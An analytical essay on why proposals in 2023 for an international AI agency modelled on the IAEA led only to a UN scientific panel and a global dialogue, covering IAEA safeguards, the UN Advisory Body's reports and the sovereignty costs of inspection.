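# Why no international AI agency modelled on the IAEA followed the endorsements of 2023

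## The IAEA and what was proposed in its image in 2023

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a similar international authority for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea. Over the next three years governments passed UN resolutions, held AI summits, and set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue, but they did not set up an agency with inspection powers. In September 2026 Finland and Norway were still calling for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

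Commentators have attributed the absence of an IAEA for AI to the limits it would place on national sovereignty, the difficulty of checking who uses how much computing power, the rivalry between the United States and China, disagreement about AI's dangers, and the lack of a disaster. Judging these explanations requires knowing what the IAEA can do and what people who called for an AI equivalent in 2023 wanted.

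### How the IAEA works

Article II of the IAEA statute requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its help serves no military purpose. The second duty has grown into the system of declarations, material accounting and inspections known as safeguards.

The IAEA can apply safeguards only where a state has signed an agreement accepting them. Its statute lets it safeguard projects it has assisted, or other nuclear activities when a state asks, but gives inspectors no general right of entry. Safeguards are widespread because a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a "comprehensive" safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty, though all five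 have volunteered some civilian facilities for safeguards.

A state with a comprehensive agreement must declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026). Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. They examine a facility's design, operating records and operations, and return regularly to check seals and collect surveillance recordings, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains. They receive some data by remote monitoring. They also take environmental samples and study satellite images, as Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025) notes. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle of collecting information on a state, designing an approach for that state, carrying out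 and evaluating the checks, and drawing a conclusion.

The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2020) describes the task as verifying that a declaration is both correct and complete. Checking correctness means confirming that the fuel on the list is in the store recorded there. Completeness, which means that nothing is missing from the list, is harder to verify because inspectors cannot count material they don't know about.

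Inspectors report any breach they find to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a Board of 35 member states, 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the General Conference of all 178 members. Governments therefore judge the breach, each with one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, explains that under Article XII.C of the statute the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

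The agency has few other powers. The Board may suspend or end the agency's technical assistance, and the General Conference can suspend a member's privileges by a two-thirds vote. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions or authorise force. Wasil and colleagues conclude that it "does not have the authority to take action directly". It supplies information to the Security Council and member states, which decide whether to act.

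Iran's case shows how long this process can take. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret programme in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, and the Security Council passed its resolutions between 2006 and 2010. The Board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025 but put off reporting it to the Council, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) records. It did not vote to send a report until September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and Russia and China voted against, according to the Express Tribune (2026). Iran called the decision unlawful, and bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* quotes its foreign ministry blaming American and Israeli attacks for the inspectors' lack of access. The Board's majority could outvote Russia and China, but both hold a veto in the Security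 Council, where the case went next.

Such cases are rare. VCDNP (2022) counted six findings of non-compliance up to that year.

### How the agency acquired its powers

The IAEA of 2023 had been built up through more than forty years of additions. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, after the more ambitious Baruch Plan of 1946 had failed. Governments negotiated the statute between 1954 and 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957.

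The agency issued its first safeguards document in 1961 and a broader one in 1965. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the earliest rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, and comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material and not just particular plants, followed in the early 1970s, but inspectors still worked mostly at sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a weapons programme alongside its safeguarded facilities. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but which each state has to accept separately. By May 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT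 NNWS* (2024), 135 of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified an Additional Protocol, and four had not yet concluded even a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

Belfield finds this history encouraging, arguing that an AI agency could start with modest duties and later take on intrusive ones, as the IAEA did. I think the dates also weaken the analogy.

States had to consent again to each extension, and the IAEA gained the inspection powers people now associate with it forty years after its founding, whereas OpenAI's leaders were thinking about the next ten years.

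### OpenAI's post of 22 May 2023

A week before OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for a national agency to license large AI models, as Quartz reported. The post, which Altman signed with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, extended the idea internationally. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even a machine with general human-level ability. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

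The agency was the second of three ideas in the post. The first was coordination among the leading developers, through either a joint project run by major governments or an agreed cap on the annual growth of frontier capabilities, backed by the agency. The third was technical research on making superintelligence safe. The proposal for the agency begins cautiously, with the statement that the world is "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts".

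The authority would cover any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. Compute is the computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The word can also mean the chips that do the computation. Belfield estimates that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and that training GPT-4, released two months before the post, took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Training on that scale requires huge data centres and a steady supply of scarce chips, and he thinks regulators of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten companies.

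A regulator can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, but a model's capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after release. Belfield explains that governments have therefore used compute thresholds as a stand-in for capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Altman and his co-founders did not choose between the two measures or propose a number, but they wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave them some hope that the scheme was workable.

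Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict how far a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Inspection and testing have fairly close counterparts at the IAEA, but the power over deployment has none in ordinary safeguards work. National regulators license reactors, and an IAEA inspector who finds the nuclear material accounts in order cannot stop a state from starting a reactor. On deployment, OpenAI's leaders were asking for a stronger body than the IAEA. They also wrote of inspecting "efforts", which in practice means companies, whereas the IAEA makes its agreements with states. They did not explain in the post how an international official would get into a company's data centre if the host government objected.

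The post proposed that the agency concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. This is narrower than the IAEA's mandate, half of which is to promote nuclear technology. Much of the IAEA's statute concerns helping poorer countries use that technology, and the post does not mention an equivalent for AI.

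Companies and open-source projects would remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The three wrote that the risks of existing systems felt comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they warned against diluting the agency's focus by applying similar standards to weaker models. Read literally, this exemption covered every model on the market in May 2023, including GPT-4, so an agency founded then would have had nothing to inspect at first.

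Companies could begin by voluntarily applying elements of what an agency might one day require. Individual countries could then do the same, and the international body would come later. A developer could take the first step alone, without committing any government. The post was specific about the agency's powers but barely addressed how anyone would obtain them. It contained no draft treaty, voting rule or budget, and no penalty for a state that refused to take part. The post also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

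### What Guterres said on 12 June 2023

Three weeks later Guterres held a press briefing in New York on misinformation on digital platforms. The UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, shows that he mentioned the agency only when an Associated Press reporter asked whether the UN should use its power to convene governments on AI. Guterres described his plan for a high-level advisory body, which began work that October, and then said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

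When the reporter asked him to expand, Guterres said that only member states could create such a body, not the UN Secretariat. He liked the IAEA because it is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also has some regulatory functions, "even if limited". OpenAI's leaders had looked to the IAEA as a model for its powers, but Guterres praised its expertise first, treated its regulatory role as a modest extra and did not mention inspectors. He was concerned about expertise, complaining in the same briefing that states and international organisations struggled to compete with the platforms in scientific and technical knowledge.

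In his next answer, he said that AI was changing so fast that it was "practically impossible" to build a solid regulatory framework "in which everything is decided forever", and that norms set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He preferred that governments, companies and others constantly revise codes of conduct and other soft law. But he thought states could make binding law for a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons.

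The two answers are compatible only if the agency he had in mind was not much like an inspectorate. Inspectors need a rule to inspect against. The IAEA's inspectors have a treaty obligation and a declared inventory, both of which stay the same long enough to be checked. A body that helps its members keep revising voluntary norms is not an inspectorate, and the phrase "knowledge-based" describes it fairly well.

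News coverage made the endorsement sound firmer than it was. *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), a Reuters story carried by Global News, opened with Guterres backing a proposal by AI executives. In the briefing, he never adopted OpenAI's list of powers, and he said of developers who call for regulation that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". His support carried prestige, but he said he had no means of acting on it until member states acted.

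### The Elders and Rishi Sunak

The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other retired leaders, had also called for an agency in May 2023. They wanted a new global architecture that drew on both the NPT and the IAEA. They also asked that poorer countries share in AI's benefits, which matched the IAEA's promotional role that OpenAI had left out. Theirs was the only call that included a procedure. They said a country or group of countries should ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, to draft a treaty establishing an international AI safety agency.

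Such a request would at least have started the legal drafting. But The Elders hold no seat in the General Assembly, and they named no country willing to make it. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who then chaired the group, repeated the call after the Seoul AI summit of 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, the group's current statement of priorities, refers to working towards "a global norm-setting body", a less ambitious goal than a treaty agency modelled on the IAEA.

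Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was the endorser who led a government. When he travelled to Washington in June, the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* described his plan for an AI summit in Britain, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body linked to CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a summary of a press report, said that he had met Altman the week before.

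Sunak's government said much less about a watchdog in its official statements. The Manila Bulletin's *UK PM in US to discuss tech, Ukraine with Biden* attributed his wish for a regulator in London to unnamed sources, and Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that he "harbors hopes" of one. The UK government press release of 7 June spoke of an "international framework", to be worked out with like-minded allies and companies. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) records that the next day, when asked about regulating AI, Sunak talked of guardrails and compared the task to the UN climate conferences. Biden said he looked to Britain to "lead the effort", according to LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023). Lokmat Times' *We need global cooperation on AI, global AI safety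 summit soon* (2023) reported that on 12 June, the day of Guterres's briefing, Sunak told a London audience that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

Sunak gave up the larger claim on 4 July. Members of Parliament asked him whether his summit would be open to all nations, including China and Russia, as the IAEA is. He replied that it would gather like-minded countries and added, "We’re a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI" (The Independent, *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*). Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, quoted him at the same session calling the summit "about just bringing people together". This was less than a month after his trip to Washington, and no other country had yet had a proposal to reject, so a defeat in negotiations cannot explain his retreat.

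### Three designs under one name

By the summer of 2023, "an IAEA for AI" could mean at least three institutions. OpenAI's leaders described an inspectorate with access to AI systems and power over their release. *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar proposal. It asked for intergovernmental bodies that would promote peaceful uses of AI and also ensure that guardrails were enforced. Guterres's remarks fit a centre of expertise better, as does the research body in Sunak's plan.

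A standards body would write common rules and leave most of the checking to national regulators. Belfield discusses one such proposal, an International AI Organisation modelled on the UN's civil aviation agency. It would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas an IAEA-like body would monitor particular firms and data centres. He regards the difference as one of degree. The Elders' "norm-setting body" also belongs in this group, although their 2023 treaty could have produced an inspectorate.

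The IAEA label was applied to such different proposals because the agency itself does several kinds of work, and anyone could point to the part they liked. Belfield lists its main tasks as developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access. These tasks demand very different things of governments. A centre of expertise needs money and scientists. A standards body needs states to agree on a text and keep it current. An inspectorate needs the states where frontier developers are based, chiefly the United States and China, to let foreign officials into their most valuable data centres and accept an outside judgement on what they find there. Neither country was among the endorsers of 2023.

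Belfield favours an agency but concedes that the 2023 calls for one came without "a substantive positive proposal". Sunak, the only endorser discussed here who led a government, had no text to propose.

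## How the agency was left out of what governments adopted

Guterres took the idea of an AI agency to governments at the Security Council on 18 July 2023, five weeks after his briefing in New York. It was the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, had convened the debate. The Council had no draft resolution to vote on, so supporters of an agency could hope for a show of interest at most.

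According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity on AI, but did not name the states. He now cited three models: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. He wanted the entity to help countries gain from AI and limit its risks, and to administer "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He described the entity more firmly than he had in June, though governments would still have to agree on the mechanisms before monitoring could begin.

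In the same speech he explained why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools could be moved around the world with very little trace. IAEA inspectors depend on material they can count and sample, so this last point weakened his own comparison.

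Several members wanted binding rules. Ecuador's representative asked for a legally binding international framework, and Gabon's for a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. The UN's advisers settled on a similar condition a year later.

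The two main host states, the United States and China, did not take up the entity Guterres proposed. The American representative described voluntary guidelines at home and a proposed political declaration on military AI. China's ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN and an international mechanism open to all countries, a description that could fit almost any institution. The ambassador also wanted each country to be free to build a system suited to its own conditions. Britain listed the existing forums it worked through and announced its autumn summit.

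Brazil's ambassador thought the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was better suited than the Security Council to a long discussion of AI, and Ghana's said the work should not be left to the Council alone. The Council, the only UN body that can impose obligations on every state, therefore ended its first debate on AI without a decision.

An inspectorate would also have lacked tests to apply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety. He warned against starting with grand policy ideas that measurement could not support.

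### An advisory body and a summit

Guterres had told the Council that he would first convene advisers. The Advisory Body sat for twelve months from 26 October 2023 and had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from governments, companies and civil society but served in a personal capacity, so none could commit a state to anything.

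At the launch, Guterres asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and AI's opportunities, but he did not mention an agency (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). He said the results would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a statement of principles and commitments on digital technology that governments planned to adopt in September 2024.

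The AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, reproduced in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, did mention a new international agency. The members could make detailed recommendations on its "functions, form, and timelines" in a second report due by 31 August 2024. The members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". These instructions weighed against an agency with inspection powers, because allowing its officials to enter a company's data centre would limit both national and industry prerogatives.

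Within a week of the launch, Sunak's government hosted its summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak had ruled out an IAEA equivalent in July, and the Bletchley Declaration does not propose one. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, including the United States and China. They agreed to identify the risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them, while each country developed its own policies according to its circumstances. Britain also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At Bletchley, governments had chosen assessment and further meetings almost a year before they did so at the UN.

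### Verification as a three-year task

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023. The United Nations' press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), referred to tasks for "a potential institution", but the members declined to propose a single model. They argued that form should follow function and listed seven functions that an international regime for AI should perform, through either one institution or a network of them.

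The UN AI Advisory Body divided these functions into fifteen smaller ones and estimated how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessment and regular policy meetings would take six to twelve months, and setting standards one to two years. Negotiating norms, which could include treaties, would take two to three years. Enforcement, emergency response, and monitoring and verification would each take three years. On that estimate, a verification scheme begun straight away could have been in place by about December 2026.

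The entry for verification describes schemes to ensure that the design, deployment and use of AI systems comply with international law. OpenAI's leaders had asked for inspection of systems above a threshold, but this entry sets no threshold. The entry for emergency response even includes "off-switches". The entry for enforcement is milder than its name suggests. It consists of mutual reassurance between states, dispute resolution, liability rules, and information-sharing that would protect commercial and national security secrets, with no penalties.

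The members borrowed selectively from the IAEA. As models for reporting AI incidents, they cited the way states use the agency to reassure one another about nuclear safety and security, and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. Both rely heavily on governments reporting on themselves. The passage does not mention the IAEA's safeguards.

Verification was thus still an official aim at the end of 2023, with a timetable but no institution to carry it out.

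### Washington's reply and the Seoul summit

The United States objected to more than verification. In its written feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, the US government called proposals for new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported that a confidential American paper making this case had been sent to foreign governments at the UN.

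American officials opposed even a scientific panel. They argued that the IPCC had succeeded because climate scientists already agreed on much, whereas AI researchers disagreed about what kind of evidence could support a claim about current or future systems. An AI panel would therefore, in their view, report its members' intuitions. The United States preferred to strengthen existing UN bodies, each dealing with AI in its own field. It had just sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which was adopted on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. It warned the Advisory Body not to read that resolution as a call for new agencies.

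In May, governments met in Seoul for a second AI summit. Ten of them and the European Union declared they would work towards a network of AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that study and test models. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. These commitments were voluntary, and the companies would set their own thresholds. The summit added some checking of frontier models, to be done by national institutes and the developers themselves.

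### The final report

The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations (2024). The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contains seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel of volunteer experts, which would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests, and special reports on new dangers
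- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested parties, held twice a year
- a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems and identify gaps
- a network of training centres that would also give researchers access to computing power and data
- a global fund to help countries that could not otherwise obtain the means to use AI
- a framework of common principles and standards for AI training data
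- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other initiatives and advise the Secretary-General

Neither the panel nor the office would have any right to examine an AI system. Governments could tell one another about serious incidents at the policy dialogue, but only if they chose to. The interim report had called for the scientific assessment to include arrangements for access to company information, but the mandate recommended for the panel lacks them.

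The Advisory Body dropped the IAEA's inspections but kept its work on spreading the technology's benefits, which OpenAI's leaders had left out. The training network, the fund and the data framework are mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI.

The members recalled that their terms of reference had included considering an international AI agency, and wrote that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". They explained this most directly in their case for the AI office. They wrote that their consultations had made it clear that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. There had also "not yet been much appetite" among member states for an expensive new organisation.

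The two explanations need different evidence. The members could learn whether states wanted an agency by asking them, and they had held more than forty consultations and briefings. They had to use their own expertise to judge whether the world needed one, and they offered less evidence on this than the finding suggests. The section on the agency includes no estimate of its cost and no comparison between the harm it might prevent and the harm their lighter proposals would fail to prevent.

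A survey for the Advisory Body helps to explain why its members found the case for an agency weak. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how concerned they were that each of fourteen kinds of harm would become substantially worse over the next eighteen months. Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, and unintended interactions between systems, came last, with average ratings of roughly three out of five. Damage to the integrity of information scored above four. An agency concentrating on existential risk, as OpenAI's leaders had wanted, would have done much of its work on the two harms that worried these experts least. The sample came from the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology envoy, and a question about the next eighteen months favours harms that people can already see. Still, the members had little evidence of expert alarm about those two harms to weigh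 against governments' reluctance.

They also thought the nuclear comparison was limited. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely under state control. AI is an "amorphous" term, and the strongest AI capabilities are spread across industry and states. The IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

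This argument works better against an agency for AI in general than against one for frontier models. The report notes that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models is in a developing country. The members called this a rough measure, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs, but it suggests that compute, an important input to frontier AI, is very unevenly distributed. OpenAI's leaders had suggested tracking compute for such an agency, but the report's passage on the agency does not discuss it.

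The remaining reason was feasibility. The members wrote that they had considered the UN's shortcomings and what it could realistically achieve within a year. They had already estimated that setting up verification would take three years, so the one-year limit ruled it out regardless of its merits.

The members considered other ways of getting governments to comply. They admired the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, without a treaty, to combat money laundering. Its members review one another's performance, and those that ignore its recommendations risk their reputations. Countries can also restrict market access for others that fall short of ICAO's standards. The members called both bodies "useful templates for AI", yet none of the seven recommendations includes peer review or a loss of market access.

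### When the Advisory Body would reconsider

The members left room for an agency later. If AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", they wrote, states might have to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. They suggested several possible thresholds:

- the prospect of someone developing AI systems that nobody could control or contain
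- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state
- indications that AI systems were showing signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024

They also said the agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance with international obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. This is a fuller account than Guterres or Sunak had given.

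The thresholds are hard to apply. "The prospect of" an uncontrollable system is a forecast, and people who disagree about AI's dangers will disagree about whether that prospect exists. The members did not say who would declare a threshold crossed. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left it to member states to decide whether to begin formal negotiations. A state that did not want an agency in 2024 could therefore keep denying that the conditions for one had been met.

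The members wrote that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". They proposed watching for threats through scientific assessments and the policy dialogue. This could help governments recognise a threat sooner, but negotiating and staffing an agency would still take years. In one precedent they cited, 94 years passed between the Hague Conventions of 1899 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

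### The Compact and the two UN bodies

According to the timeline in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* slides, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024. The body's final report had come out three days earlier, when negotiators had already been working on the Compact for months. Devex quoted a draft of 1 April that recognised a "central role" for the UN in supporting AI governance. Even if the final report had recommended an agency, governments would not have had time to negotiate one into the Compact.

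For most of the negotiations, the Advisory Body's published advice was the interim report, which included verification. Governments adopted two of the items that the Advisory Body had expected to take less than a year. In the Compact, they committed to establishing an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance. They also called on standards organisations to cooperate, but the Compact created no body to inspect AI systems or verify how states and companies behaved.

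The Paris and Delhi summits did not produce an inspectorate, and they moved away from Bletchley's emphasis on safety. In Paris, in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. That July, China proposed an AI cooperation organisation of its own. The Delhi summit of February 2026 concentrated on AI's practical benefits and on access for developing countries.

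In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution setting out how the two UN bodies would work. The Scientific Panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue brings governments and others together once a year, rather than twice as the Advisory Body had wanted, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

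The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The 2025 resolution gave it a mandate to discuss AI governance but no power to order an inspection or decide whether a state or company had broken a rule.

### Which functions survived

The table compares Guterres's proposal to the UN Security Council with the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, the recommendations in its final report, and the bodies that governments later created. The periods in the third column are the Advisory Body's estimates of how long each function would take to set up.

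| Function | Guterres, July 2023 | Interim report, December 2023 | Final recommendations, September 2024 | UN bodies created by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | A pool of expertise for all countries | Scientific assessment and horizon-scanning (6–12 months) | Scientific panel with an annual report | Scientific Panel |
| Convening states | Support for collective efforts to govern AI | Regular meetings on AI policy (6–12 months) | Policy dialogue twice a year | Global Dialogue, once a year |
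| Setting standards | A need for global standards, with ICAO as one model | Global consensus on standards (12–24 months) | Exchange to register and debate standards | None |
| Verifying | Monitoring, through mechanisms that states agree on | Oversight and verification schemes (36 months) | None; a possible task for a future agency | None |
| Enforcing | No specific power | Dispute resolution, liability and mutual reassurance (36 months) | None; a possible power of a future agency | None |

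Assessment and convening survived every stage, although the meetings became less frequent. Standard-setting gradually weakened. The interim report called for global consensus on standards, whereas the final report recommended a place to register and discuss standards written by other organisations. Verification was on the Advisory Body's list of necessary functions in December 2023, but by September 2024 it was in neither the recommendations nor the Compact.

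The UN proposals for enforcement were weak from the start. Guterres had not asked for a specific enforcement power, and even the enforcement described in the interim report was closer to arbitration than punishment. The sweeping powers that OpenAI's leaders had described, such as restricting a model's deployment, were not proposed to governments in any of these UN texts.

### What an explanation has to account for

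No government tabled a proposal for an IAEA for AI in the Security Council, at the AI summits or in the General Assembly, so it is misleading to say that governments rejected one. The Security Council had no text before it, and the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi were not decisions on a proposed treaty. In the General Assembly, where The Elders had wanted a country to begin the process, governments negotiated the details of a panel and a dialogue. The closest thing to a rejection after debate came from the Advisory Body, a group of individuals rather than governments, which considered an agency and advised against it for the time being.

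Governments and advisers replaced several of the functions an agency might have performed with something weaker. An annual summary of published research replaced monitoring. The Advisory Body proposed incident reporting in 2023 but made it voluntary in 2024. Sunak had talked of a watchdog, but the result was a summit and a scientific report.

Governments adopted assessment and dialogue but not inspection, partly because the first two cost less and required less of states. A panel can summarise published research without entering a data centre, and a government can attend a dialogue without changing any of its policies. These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also opposed new panels and mechanisms in 2024, and governments still agreed to them.

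The panel and the dialogue also had benefits for countries left out of AI initiatives outside the UN. The Advisory Body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent initiatives of this kind, while only seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every one. A UN dialogue offered the excluded countries a seat in discussions that had been going on without them, and a UN panel offered expertise that few of them could afford alone. An inspectorate offered them less of immediate use. Inspection had opponents and lacked a similar group of supporters, and an explanation has to account for both.

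Sunak dropped the watchdog in July 2023, before anyone had negotiated over it. At the UN, verification was dropped between December 2023 and September 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 and events at the Paris and Delhi summits may help to explain why nobody revived the idea, but they came too late to explain why inspection was left out.

The difficulty of verifying compute also cannot fully explain why the agency was left out. It would explain why there are no inspectors, but the Advisory Body did not even recommend that governments review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do.

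Most countries also had little to fear from inspection, because so few companies were at the frontier that an agency would have sent inspectors to only a handful of countries. Resistance from those countries might explain why an agency would have failed, but not why none of the others put forward a draft and made them refuse it in public.

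## What inspection would have cost states in sovereignty

A state gives up some authority when it lets an outside body inspect, judge or restrict activity on its territory. International relations scholars call this loss a sovereignty cost and use it to explain why governments often prefer "soft" law to "hard" law. Hard law binds its members, states their duties precisely and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement becomes softer as any of these features weakens.

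Soft agreements are faster to negotiate and easier to revise than hard ones, and governments give up less sovereignty by joining them. Hard agreements make promises more believable because a state that breaks one faces worse consequences. Governments tend to accept them when they have much to gain from cooperation and cheating by others would hurt. The authority that OpenAI's leaders described in May 2023 would have been hard in every respect, whereas the UN's Global Dialogue is entirely soft, since it gives states no precise duties and has no body to apply them.

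Some legal scholars think critics of international bodies exaggerate how much sovereignty states lose by joining them. A government exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and how much it gives up depends on what the body may decide and how independent it is of its members. An AI agency could have limited states' sovereignty in at least three ways, and states have accepted some of these limits without the others.

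### Authority, secrets and votes

If an international body can forbid the release of a model, the national government loses final authority over what its companies sell. In China, one of the two main host states in 2023, rules that took effect that August required security assessments for many public chatbots, so an agency would have intruded on a power the state already used. The United States, the other main host, had no law for licensing AI models, so an agency would have held a power over American companies that Congress had not given federal officials.

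Inspection can also expose a developer's most valuable secrets, which include its training methods and its model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Wasil and colleagues accept that governments may have good reason to guard these secrets. Data centres can also hold military or intelligence work unrelated to the model under inspection.

Finally, other states' votes may bind a government that disagrees with them. Russia and China experienced a mild form of this when the IAEA's Board outvoted them over Iran. States can avoid it by insisting on consensus, but then any member can block a decision. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the control lists, so other members have had to add controls outside the group.

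The START treaties, which cut American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, show that a state can accept inspection by a rival and still refuse to let others overrule it. Under the first treaty, each side stationed inspectors permanently at certain of the other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Both powers revealed a great deal to their main military rival, but the commission that handled disputes worked by consensus, so neither could be outvoted.

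### What each of OpenAI's powers would have cost

The table covers the powers OpenAI listed in its post and the cap on the growth of frontier capabilities that OpenAI suggested such an agency could back. The post did not discuss the costs to sovereignty, so those in the table are inferences.

| Power | Main sovereignty cost | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking compute and energy use | Some exposure of commercial and military capacity | States with large data centres |
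| Inspecting systems | Exposure of model weights, methods and unrelated work | Host states and their developers |
| Requiring audits | Exposure of secrets, which national auditors could limit | Host states and their developers |
| Testing against safety standards | Being bound by standards that other states helped to write | Host states |
| Restricting deployment | Loss of authority over firms, possibly by other states' votes | Host states |
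| Setting levels of security | Loss of authority, and exposure of weak defences | Host states and their developers |
| Capping capability growth | All three costs | Host states |

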